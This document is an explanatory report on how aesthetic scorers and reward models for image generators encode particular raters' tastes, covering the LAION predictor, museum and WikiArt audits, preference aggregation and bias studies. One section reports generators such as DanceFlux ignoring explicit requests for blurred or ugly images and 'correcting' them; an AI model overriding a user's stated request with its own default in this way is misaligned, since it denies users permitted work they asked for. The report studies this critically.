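The ratings came from three datasets. The largest is AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) compiled from DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) contains AI-generated pictures that users rated in online communities for AI art. LAION added LAION-Logos, a set of images from LAION-5B, to teach the predictor about pictures with lettering.

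| Dataset | Images | Share of training images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 201 | Photography contest members |
| SAC | 146,372 | 34% | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1 | 18 volunteers |

Schuhmann included each dataset once, again because he liked the results. Every image therefore counts equally, however many people rated it, which gives some raters far more influence than others. Contest members cast about 54 million votes, an average of 210 per photo, while SAC images average 1.2 ratings each, so one SAC rating carries about as much weight as 175 contest votes. The 50 most active SAC raters supplied 87.4% of that dataset's ratings, or roughly 30% of all the labels the predictor learned from. They and the 18 logo volunteers together account for over a third of the labels.

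The labels also differ in reliability. If people's scores for an image have a standard deviation of 1.4, an average of 210 votes typically misses the group's true average by about 0.1 points, while a single rating misses it by 1.4. Such errors partly cancel out over many images, but one person's consistent preferences do not, so if a prolific SAC rater loved dragons, the predictor could learn to give dragon images higher scores.

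Both large groups of raters were mostly Western. SAC's documentation assumes that most participants lived in the United States and Europe, and warns that their taste leans "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active DPChallenge reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Most were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities.

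According to Schuhmann's announcement, the predictor estimates people's answers to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" But the contest members scored how well a photo met the contest's theme, usually with an eye to technique, which is closer to evaluating a photo than to liking it. A member could give a well-lit photo of a wasp a 9 without liking it. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014) found that 77% of the members' comments on AVA photos contained at least one technical word such as "exposure" or "lighting".

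The themes create another problem, because scores from different contests aren't directly comparable. Photos in a contest called "Skyscape" averaged 5.64, while those in "Despair" and "Fear" averaged about 4.8. Murray and colleagues suggest that unpleasant themes lower people's judgements of beauty. Harder themes may also produce weaker photos. In either case, a model trained on the raw scores will tend to give a frightening picture a lower score, even if the picture would have won its contest.

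### The disagreement that averaging removed

AVA contains the full distribution of votes for every photo. Among photos with similar averages, Murray and colleagues found that those with a wide spread of votes tended to be edgy or open to interpretation, while those with a narrow spread had conventional subjects and styles. They inspected the photos to reach this conclusion and did not measure conventionality.

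One of their examples is an entry to a contest called "Faceless". Its average score was 5.46, close to the average for all photos, but its variance was 5.27, or a standard deviation of 2.3. Comments showed that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. The distributions in AVA mostly follow a bell curve. If this one did, about 19% of voters gave the photo an 8 or more, compared with 7% for a photo with the same average and a standard deviation of 1.4. The predictor trained on averages, so it would get the same label for both photos.

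Photos that averaged above 6.6 had more varied votes than those in the middle of the scale. Some of the contests' favourites were therefore divisive, so averaging doesn't always favour bland pictures. But a developer who has only the averages can't tell which favourites were divisive.

Keeping the spread of votes was possible for AVA. *NIMA* (2017), an earlier neural network, used AVA to predict how votes would be distributed over the ten scores. About half of AVA's photos have a standard deviation above 1.4, so there was plenty of disagreement to learn from. But the same approach would have failed for the other two datasets, which supplied about 40% of the predictor's training images, because most of their images have a single rating.

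### Captions above the cut-off

Taylor and colleagues interpret the predictor's scores as reflecting three "gazes", or habits of looking, rooted in Western art history. The habits are judging art by white, Western taste (the imperial gaze), valuing resemblance to the visible world (the realist gaze), and treating women as something for men to look at (the male gaze).

The evidence for the male gaze comes from captions. The researchers searched for words that refer to groups of people and calculated each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word occurs among high-scoring images with how often it occurs overall:

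$$\text{PMI}(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid s \geq 6.5)}{P(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of all captions that contain the term $t$, and $P(t \mid s \geq 6.5)$ is the share among captions of images that score at least 6.5. If a term appears in 1 caption per 1,000 overall and in 3 per 1,000 above the cut-off, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is positive. A term equally common in both has a PMI of 0.

Words for women had the highest PMI of all the terms, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common above the cut-off than expected. Hindu, Buddhist and Christian terms were over-represented, and Jewish and Muslim terms were under-represented. The comparison covers only images that scored at least 4.5, the minimum for LAION's aesthetic dataset. That first cut dropped about half of the English images, and the comparison can't show whom it removed.

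PMI doesn't show how many images are involved. Above the cut-off, 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of the subset, mentioned a woman or women. The counts were 102 for "gay", 20 for "lesbian", 9 for "transgender", 2 for "bisexual" and 0 for "non-binary". A PMI based on two captions is unreliable, since one more or one fewer would change it greatly. The low counts still matter, because a generator can't learn much about a group from so few labelled pictures.

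The searches for "white" and for "Latino", "Latina" and "Latinx" had the same PMI, −0.95, so both were only about 40% or 50% as common as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. But 9,617 captions contained "white" and only 26 contained one of the Latin American terms. "White" is also a colour, and the search would have counted white dresses, white walls and black-and-white photos, so its PMI is weak evidence about white people. Words such as "European" have a different problem. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention that someone in a picture is white, because they treat it as the default, so a low count doesn't mean that few white people are in the images.

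About 52% of the images scoring above 6.5 came from just 25 websites. Many of these, such as DeviantArt and 500px, were places where independent artists and photographers show or sell work. The captions also come from the websites, and Buschek and Thorp show that sellers often write them for search engines. If photographers on these sites sell more portraits of women than of men, a predictor that favours professional portraits will select more women even if gender has no effect on its scores.

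The bias would then come from the photographers rather than the predictor, but the resulting dataset would be just as skewed. Other evidence on the male gaze is mixed. In AVA, four of the five contests with the most votes per photo involved nudes or lingerie, so these subjects attracted voters, though voters may not have scored them highly. When Taylor and colleagues scored 1,923 nude paintings, only three reached 6.5. A direct test would check whether portraits of women still score higher than portraits of men with the same pose, lighting and background.

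### Vases and paintings at the Metropolitan Museum

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor for an imperial gaze by using it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. The table shows 10 of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
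| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
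| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian work reached 6.5, and Taylor and colleagues treat this as evidence of the imperial gaze. Japanese art is the main exception, with 60 woodblock prints among the 177, 55 of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige. The researchers argue that this fits their reading because Western artists have long been fascinated by the East.

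The scores by department suggest a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, but it had the lowest median of all 19 departments and no image scoring above 6.5. European sculpture and decorative arts had almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. These low-scoring departments all consist largely of three-dimensional objects. The predictor scores the museum's photograph of a vase, which is usually a plain picture taken for documentation. Members of a photography contest would probably not have voted for such a picture, whoever made the vase.

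The absolute numbers support this. Among European sculpture and decorative arts, one image in 37,709 scored 6.5 or higher. At that rate, we would expect 0.16 images from the 6,191 in the African, American and Oceanian department, so a count of zero is unsurprising. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the result. Comparing similar works, such as Persian manuscript paintings and European paintings of the same approximate size and subject, would separate the two explanations.

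Even if the predictor responds only to flatness, a culture represented in museums mainly by masks, textiles and vessels would lose more of its art to the filter than one known for oil paintings. Fifteen of the 19 departments, including Asian, Islamic and Egyptian art, would lose more than half of their images at the cut-off of 5 that Stable Diffusion V1 used. A generator trained on few images of such objects will probably draw them badly, whatever caused the low scores.

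### Paris streets and abstract canvases

Paintings avoid the problem of photographed objects. Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Most of the works are by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. WikiArt classifies works by style and by genre, meaning what they depict.

| Genre or style | Works | Median score | Share scored 6.5 or more |
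|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0% |

Two French artists may account for most of the high rate for cityscapes. Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard painted city streets, and 376 of their 384 works reached 6.5. If WikiArt classes all of these works as cityscapes, then 163 of the remaining 4,218 cityscapes (3.9%) reached 6.5, about the same rate as for landscapes. Only one of Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Dalí's 479 or Warhol's 107 did.

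This is the clearest evidence for any of the three gazes, because it compares paintings with paintings, in large numbers. It also fits the training data, since AVA consists of photographs. Taylor and colleagues conclude that "a measure of photorealism" could be a more accurate description of the predictor. That term is a little too narrow, because Impressionist works, with their visible brushstrokes, scored as well as realist ones, and Hokusai's prints use flat areas of colour. Recognisable scenes and faces in a familiar style seem to score well, which is close to what Murray and colleagues called conventional.

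A developer can train an image generator on pictures that the predictor scored highly, then use the same predictor to grade the generator's output. A high grade may show only that the generator has learned to imitate the pictures the filter selected, and an artist who wants strange or abstract images would have no reason to trust the grade.

### Baidu's replacement

The Chinese technology company Baidu also examined the predictor while building an image generator. Its *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports different biases from those in the audit. It finds that the predictor scores AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots too highly, and attributes this to training data from AI-art communities. That can be only part of the explanation, because such data made up about a third of the training images.

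The two accounts are compatible. Taylor and colleagues scored mostly historical art, while Baidu looked at a mixture of modern web images, and a predictor can favour landscapes in one collection and anime in the other. But Baidu's examples of these biases are a small set of images that its own team selected. Calling a score biased also assumes that there is a correct one. If AI enthusiasts like anime more than Baidu's raters do, a high score for anime reflects a difference in taste between the two groups.

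Baidu trained its own scorer, ERNIE-Image-Aes, on pairwise judgements, which many reward models for image generators also learn from. Raters saw two images at a time and chose the more aesthetically pleasing one. This avoids the drift that occurs when a person's idea of a 7 changes during a long session. Baidu paired the images using a Swiss-system tournament, a format common in chess, in which each round matches competitors with similar results so far. For 1,000 images, nine rounds take 4,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

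Raters had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement to take part. Baidu reports that aesthetic sensitivity varies a lot between people and that training alone can't reliably improve it. Like the screening of taste panels, the test may also exclude careful people whose taste differs from the test writers'.

The raters who passed still disagreed. When several of them worked on the same tournament, their different standards made the results inconsistent, so Baidu had each person complete a separate tournament and combined the labels afterwards. Before combining them, Baidu had a separate ranking for each rater, which a developer would need to fit scores to individuals, but the finished scorer gives each image the same score for everyone.

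To compare scorers, Baidu built a benchmark of 1,000 images, about half of them photographs and a quarter illustrations or anime. Its raters had backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, and came from institutions including the Central Academy of Fine Arts, the Communication University of China and several international programmes. The table shows each scorer's rank correlation with the raters' judgements. ArtiMuse and UniPercept are other recent scorers, and Baidu built its own by training ArtiMuse further.

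| Scorer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 0.29 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 |

The new scorer clearly predicts these raters' judgments better. Some of the gain is probably a real improvement that most people would recognise, since Baidu trained it on a wider range of images and started from a much larger model. But Baidu used the same method and screening test for the training labels and the benchmark, which gave its scorer an advantage over the other three. The four might rank differently on a benchmark with ratings from DPChallenge members.

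Baidu's scorer therefore replaces the taste of photography hobbyists and AI enthusiasts with that of people who passed an aesthetic test, and art and design specialists now judge how well it works. Baidu complains that ArtiMuse gave high scores to amateur photos of group dancing in public parks, photos that Baidu believes most people find undistinguished. The benchmark can't confirm what most people think, because its raters are specialists. The dancers and their families might well prefer those photos to a moody street scene shot on film.

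How a developer uses the scores can matter as much as who supplied the ratings. Baidu first sorts its images into 10,000 categories, then samples more often from the higher-scoring images within each one, instead of applying a single cut-off. A photo of a carved mask would then be ranked mainly against similar photos rather than photos of Paris at dusk. This should protect unusual subjects better than LAION's filter did, although categories with low average scores still receive less weight.

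Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing the general beauty score with measures that describe an image, such as how photorealistic it is, without judging whether that is good. AVA offers a starting point, because Murray and colleagues labelled some of its photos with 14 styles, including motion blur, silhouettes and long exposure. A developer would still have to decide how many blurred or abstract pictures to include, but others could see that decision and object to it more easily than to a cut-off of 6.5 on a scale of beauty.

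## Reward models for image generation: one score for many tastes

LAION's predictor learned from ratings of single images, and developers used it mainly to choose training data. Many newer scorers learn from choices between two images, and developers also use them to train image generators. Researchers call such a scorer a reward model, because training rewards the generator for producing images that score highly. When raters disagree, a single score still ranks one image above the other, and the higher-ranked image isn't always the one most raters preferred.

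### From a choice between two images to a trained generator

A developer generates two images from a prompt, such as "a cat on a windowsill", and a rater picks one. From many such choices, a model learns to score each image for its prompt. As in the film rankings, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance $P$ that a rater picks a given image. The training loss is $-\log P$ for the image that the rater chose. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that image a 50% chance and 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance, so reducing the loss raises the scores of chosen images and lowers those of rejected ones.

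The simplest way to use the finished reward model is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the reward model to fine-tune the generator. The generator produces images for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The generator learns only from the scores, so it can't learn anything about the raters that the scores leave out.

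*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) points out that raters also answer different questions in different datasets. The data for the reward model PickScore came from users who clicked the image they personally preferred, a question about liking. The raters for ImageReward judged each image's fidelity, harmlessness and match to the text, which is closer to evaluation. The instructions for the HPS (Human Preference Score) series mixed personal appeal with image quality and match to the text.

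### Three images and two groups of raters

Suppose 60% of people rank three images A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the images win as follows.

| Image | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers image A to each of the others, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model puts B first, since its scores must give each image as many expected wins as it actually had, and a higher score means more expected wins. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives B 1.55 and A 1.24. These scores predict that A will beat B in 42% of comparisons, although 60% of people prefer A.

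*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this holds in general. A Bradley–Terry score ranks items by their average win rate, which amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Here A would average 1.2 points per voter, B 1.4 and C 0.4.

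The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a model that can give each item any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and the choice of pairs can change the winner. In the example, A moves into first place if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either image with C. A also wins if the developer leaves C out, even though C is nobody's first choice.

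The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%.

Putting B first is defensible, because everyone ranks it first or second while 40% of people rank A last. B might be a good choice for a generator with one style for all its users. But its developer couldn't truthfully say that most people prefer B to A.

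### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. It asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If most customers are well off, most will prefer other content, and the chatbot will learn to leave the grant out, even though the information would help the other customers a lot and bother the majority only slightly.

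They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. A click records which option a person prefers but not by how much, so mild and strong preferences produce the same data.

The two rankings agree if people's scores vary around the average independently and in the same way for every item. This probably isn't true of pictures. In the photography contests that supplied most of LAION's ratings, voters agreed closely about some photos and disagreed widely about others.

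### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model should predict a distribution of scores for each item, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, each item $a$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

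where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A second version, called categorical, gives each item a probability for every point on a fixed scale, so it can represent an item that people either love or hate.

A mean and a standard deviation for each image can describe the three images much better than a single score can. Suppose A has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 20, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.2. The formula gives A a 59% chance against B and 61% against C, and B almost 100% against C. These are close to the real win rates, and A's large standard deviation shows that it is the divisive image.

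The researchers tested the method on chatbot replies, not images. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the model did not know which standard applied to which pair. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu_a)}{\text{Var}(\mu_a) + \text{average of } \sigma_a^2}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. With the normal version, it was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for one trained on both. The method therefore detected that the combined data contained a conflict.

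They then tried scoring each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, so a reply had to look acceptable even by an unfavourable standard. The table shows how often each model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts.

| Model and score | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply |
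|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the researchers used the means instead, both versions gave harmful replies the higher score more often than the ordinary reward model did.

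The same caution could do harm when the subject is taste. If one group finds a reply dangerous, that is a good reason to avoid it, but people may still want a painting that another group dislikes. In the three-image example, the 1st percentile is about −41 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Ranking by these numbers gives B, C, A, which is the minority's order and puts the majority's favourite last.

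As with the ratings of the dish, a distribution shows that people disagree about A but doesn't show who likes it, so the model can't give A to the people who would enjoy it. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when the estimated distributions are accurate.

### HPSv3 and its filter

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to images. Its reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, to reduce the effect of uncertain or mistaken labels. This improved accuracy modestly over an ordinary loss, from 70.6% to 72.8% on PickScore's test data and from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPSv3's own test data.

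Ma and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before training. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, and prospective raters had to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Between 9 and 19 raters who passed then judged each new pair, and the pair was kept for training only if its "confidence" reached 95%. In one published example, eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 98%, so confidence is not simply the share of raters who agreed.

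Such a filter can change which image wins. Suppose nine raters judge each pair, and the pair is kept if at least eight agree. If the population is split 60 to 40, a pair is kept about 7% of the time, and in 95% of those cases its label matches the majority's preference. In the three-image example, A would then win about 95% of its remaining comparisons with B and with C, so a Bradley–Terry model would rank A first instead of the compromise image that ranks first without the filter. The score would barely reflect the preferences of the other 40%.

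Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the filter discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would appear. They also note that 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. But only 652,000 of HPSv3's roughly 1.5 million training pairs came from the filtered set. Another 250,000 came from an older dataset, from which a model had selected suitable pairs. The remaining 620,000 came from the PickScore and ImageReward datasets and from choices by users of the image generator Midjourney, so HPSv3 did learn from some contested judgements.

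### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues studied what happens when a user asks for something that most people dislike. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, and had a language model rewrite each to request two to four qualities that raters normally mark down, such as blur or poor lighting. In one example from their dataset, *aas benchmark 2*, a caption about a woman smiling on the phone is rewritten to ask for clashing, muddy colours and an unfinished look.

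Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A language model then judged which of the two better fitted the rewritten caption. In the table, a request counts as ignored if the judge did not choose the image made from the rewritten caption. This test is easy to pass, since even a slight move towards the requested look could count as success.

| Generator | Training | Requests ignored |
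|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Standard version | 44.0% |
| DanceFlux | Flux, strongly tuned to general preferences | 63.7% |
| PrefFlux | Flux, tuned to general preferences | 40.3% |
| Flux Krea | Unaligned Flux, tuned to narrower preferences | 21.7% |
| SDXL | Standard version | 28.3% |
| Playground | Related to SDXL, tuned to general preferences | 42.0% |
| SD3.5M | Standard version | 29.3% |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | Tuned with PickScore | 31.3% |
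| SD3.5M-GenEval | Tuned to follow instructions | 27.7% |
| Nano Banana | Google's image model | 1.0% |

DanceFlux and Playground failed to follow requests significantly more often than the models they were compared with. PrefFlux did slightly better than Flux Dev, and the difference between SD3.5M and its PickScore version was not significant. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always make a generator worse at following requests, and the effect seems to depend on the strength and type of training.

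The researchers also gave DanceFlux images in which Nano Banana had already produced the requested flaws, and repeated the request. DanceFlux cleaned up the images, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for Flux Krea. DanceFlux's failures therefore can't all come from starting with a conventional picture.

Some reward models would encourage this behaviour. Guo and colleagues gave the models the rewritten caption with both images and checked whether the image that the judge had chosen got the higher score.

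| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP measure only how well an image matches a text, and many reward models build on one or the other. CLIP and BLIP's high scores show that recognising the requested flaws is not especially difficult. HPSv3, however, chose the wrong image more than half the time. Its training helps to explain why, since Ma and colleagues told raters to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as the match between image and text. Few ordinary prompts ask for blur, so a model can learn to prefer sharper images and rarely be wrong.

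In a second test, the researchers generated a happy face, edited it to look angry, fearful or sad, and gave the reward models a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the right face for 19% of the angry prompts, 32% of the fearful ones and 44% of the sad ones. ImageReward did so for 55%, 49% and 77%. The happy face was always the original, though, so a model that gives edited images lower scores would favour it whatever the prompt. Repeating the test with angry originals edited to look happy would show whether the models favour happy faces or unedited images.

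### The score for *The Scream*

Guo and colleagues also scored famous paintings, using a factual caption for each. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23. Nano Banana's images for the original COCO captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98, so the painting scored 2.3 standard deviations below that average.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with rewritten captions. HPSv3 learned from pairs of images with the same prompt, and its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every score for one prompt would leave that loss unchanged, so a 5 for one caption doesn't necessarily mean a worse image than a 12 for another. A better test would compare the painting with generated images for the same caption.

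*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score. That score would have matched the opinion of his contemporaries but not the painting's later reputation. But most work that people reject at first never becomes admired, so a developer can't fix the problem by rewarding unpopular images.

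### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues found a bias towards attractive faces in both raters and reward models. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was.

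Of the two real photographs in each set, people tended to rank higher the one whose face they found more attractive. They did this even when the instruction mentioned only quality, though the effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetics. People rated attractiveness after they ranked the images, so some may have rated a face as attractive because they had already ranked it highly. The researchers also assume that the real photographs were of similar quality, but a flattering photograph may be a better one.

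Public leaderboards rank generators from similar choices, so Mannering and colleagues used their participants' answers to simulate one. When they paired generated faces with less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by 124 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller.

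To test the reward models, the researchers used software that changes one of 40 facial attributes at a time, such as hair colour or face shape. Of these edits, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, at 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward the correlation was 0.30, and the effect disappeared with detailed captions. ImageReward's instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste, which may explain the difference.

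In one experiment, researchers guided three image generators towards higher scores from the reward model HPSv2.1 for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one of them, PixArt-α, this raised the predicted attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning a generator on preference scores also made its faces younger and more female.

Mannering and colleagues removed most of the bias with a simple correction that adjusts each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. But the predictions came from a model trained on one dataset's labels of who is attractive, so the correction could leave a preference for faces that other people find attractive.

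### Skin tone and fidelity to the original photograph

Another audit seems to point the other way. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the LAION predictor, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward on photographs of 210 real people. Each person appeared in seven versions, identical except for slightly lighter or darker skin.

With the LAION predictor and PickScore, the original photograph scored near the top, and making the skin lighter or darker lowered the score. If these scorers favored lighter skin, scores should have risen as the skin became lighter. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin had about the same effect as changing the skin. Xu concludes that the two scorers respond to departures from the original photograph rather than to skin tone itself.

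The result is narrower than the title suggests. The changes barely affected HPSv2's scores, and their effect on ImageReward's scores was too weak to be clear. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for fidelity.

Xu repeated the test on 54 AI-generated faces. The LAION predictor clearly favoured darker skin in these images, and choosing the highest-scoring of four versions shifted the skin tone by about one step on a six-step scale. This shift almost vanished on real photographs, so testing only generated faces would have suggested a strong bias that doesn't carry over to real ones.

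The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Mannering and colleagues changed facial features and compared different faces, while Xu changed only the lightness of the same face. A scorer can give higher scores to attractive faces and lower scores to altered photographs, and PickScore appears to do both. A penalty for alteration can't easily explain the attractiveness result, because it would lower the score whether an edit made the face more or less attractive. That would produce little correlation between the change in attractiveness and the score.

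Xu's findings give a reason to be cautious about the edited faces, since the "attractive" edit may also change lighting or sharpness. Mannering and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring unedited photographs with HPSv3, and those scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35. But the photographs show different people in different settings, so they also differ in composition, a problem Xu's method avoids.

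Xu's audit also does not rule out bias between demographic groups, because people of different races differ in hair and facial features as well as skin tone. Xu describes a larger audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) that compared images of people from different groups. Optimising images with ImageReward or HPS changed the apparent race of more than 80% of Black subjects to White. A scorer could have this effect even if a small change in skin lightness did not alter its scores.

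### A common default and an explicit request

There is a good case for training generators on common preferences. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" probably wants the dog in focus, with four legs and decent lighting. Most prompts don't mention such things, so the generator needs a default, and the preferences of many raters are a better guide than whatever the training data happened to contain. Without that default, most users would have to write longer prompts to get the picture they wanted.

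Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences by default, but they argue that an explicit request should override them. They compare a generator that refuses such requests to photo-editing software that won't let people blur a picture. Majority preferences are useful evidence of what a user wants when the user hasn't said, but much weaker evidence when the user has asked for blur. Honouring the request doesn't disadvantage other users, and Nano Banana's results suggest that one model can serve both groups, since it followed 99% of the unusual requests and also makes good conventional images.

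Some requests are harder to interpret. A person who asks for a sad clown probably still wants a well-made picture, while a person who asks for a badly lit clown wants the bad lighting. A developer could train one score for how well the image matches the request and another for general appeal, and use the second only to choose between images that match equally well. Before using a reward model, the developer could also run a test like the one with rewritten captions and reject any model that keeps choosing the prettier image over the requested one.

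On their conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues also call for a control that lets users set how strongly general preferences apply. People who dislike the polished look but can't describe what they would like instead could use it to reduce that look. The control would not help them find what they do like, because weakening the general preference gives the generator no information about their own.

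## Offensive or harmless: training on each rater's answer instead of the majority's

A website that moderates comments usually has to keep or remove each one for everybody, whereas an image generator can give different users different pictures. Many sites rely on classifiers that learned from people's labels of toxicity, meaning language that is rude, hateful or threatening. The choice of whose labels to follow affects which comments disappear, which is one reason researchers have developed methods for preserving disagreement among raters mainly on toxicity and hate speech. The other reason is that a model can learn how raters differ only if it knows which rater gave which label, and several toxicity datasets record this. Some also record the raters' age, gender, race or politics.

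### Who finds which posts offensive

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, and five contained swearing but no prejudice. The other five contained neither, but used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. The table shows how their answers correlated with their ratings, with a dash where the researchers reported no significant link.

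| Rater's beliefs | Prejudiced posts rated offensive | Swearing rated offensive | African American English rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 | – |

Conservative raters found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing more offensive. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding a point to all the conservatives' ratings.

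The raters' race mattered much less than their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. That difference accounts for about 1% of the variation between raters, while scores for racist beliefs account for about 26%. Part of that 26% is unsurprising, because the questionnaire measured whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts played down racism against Black people.

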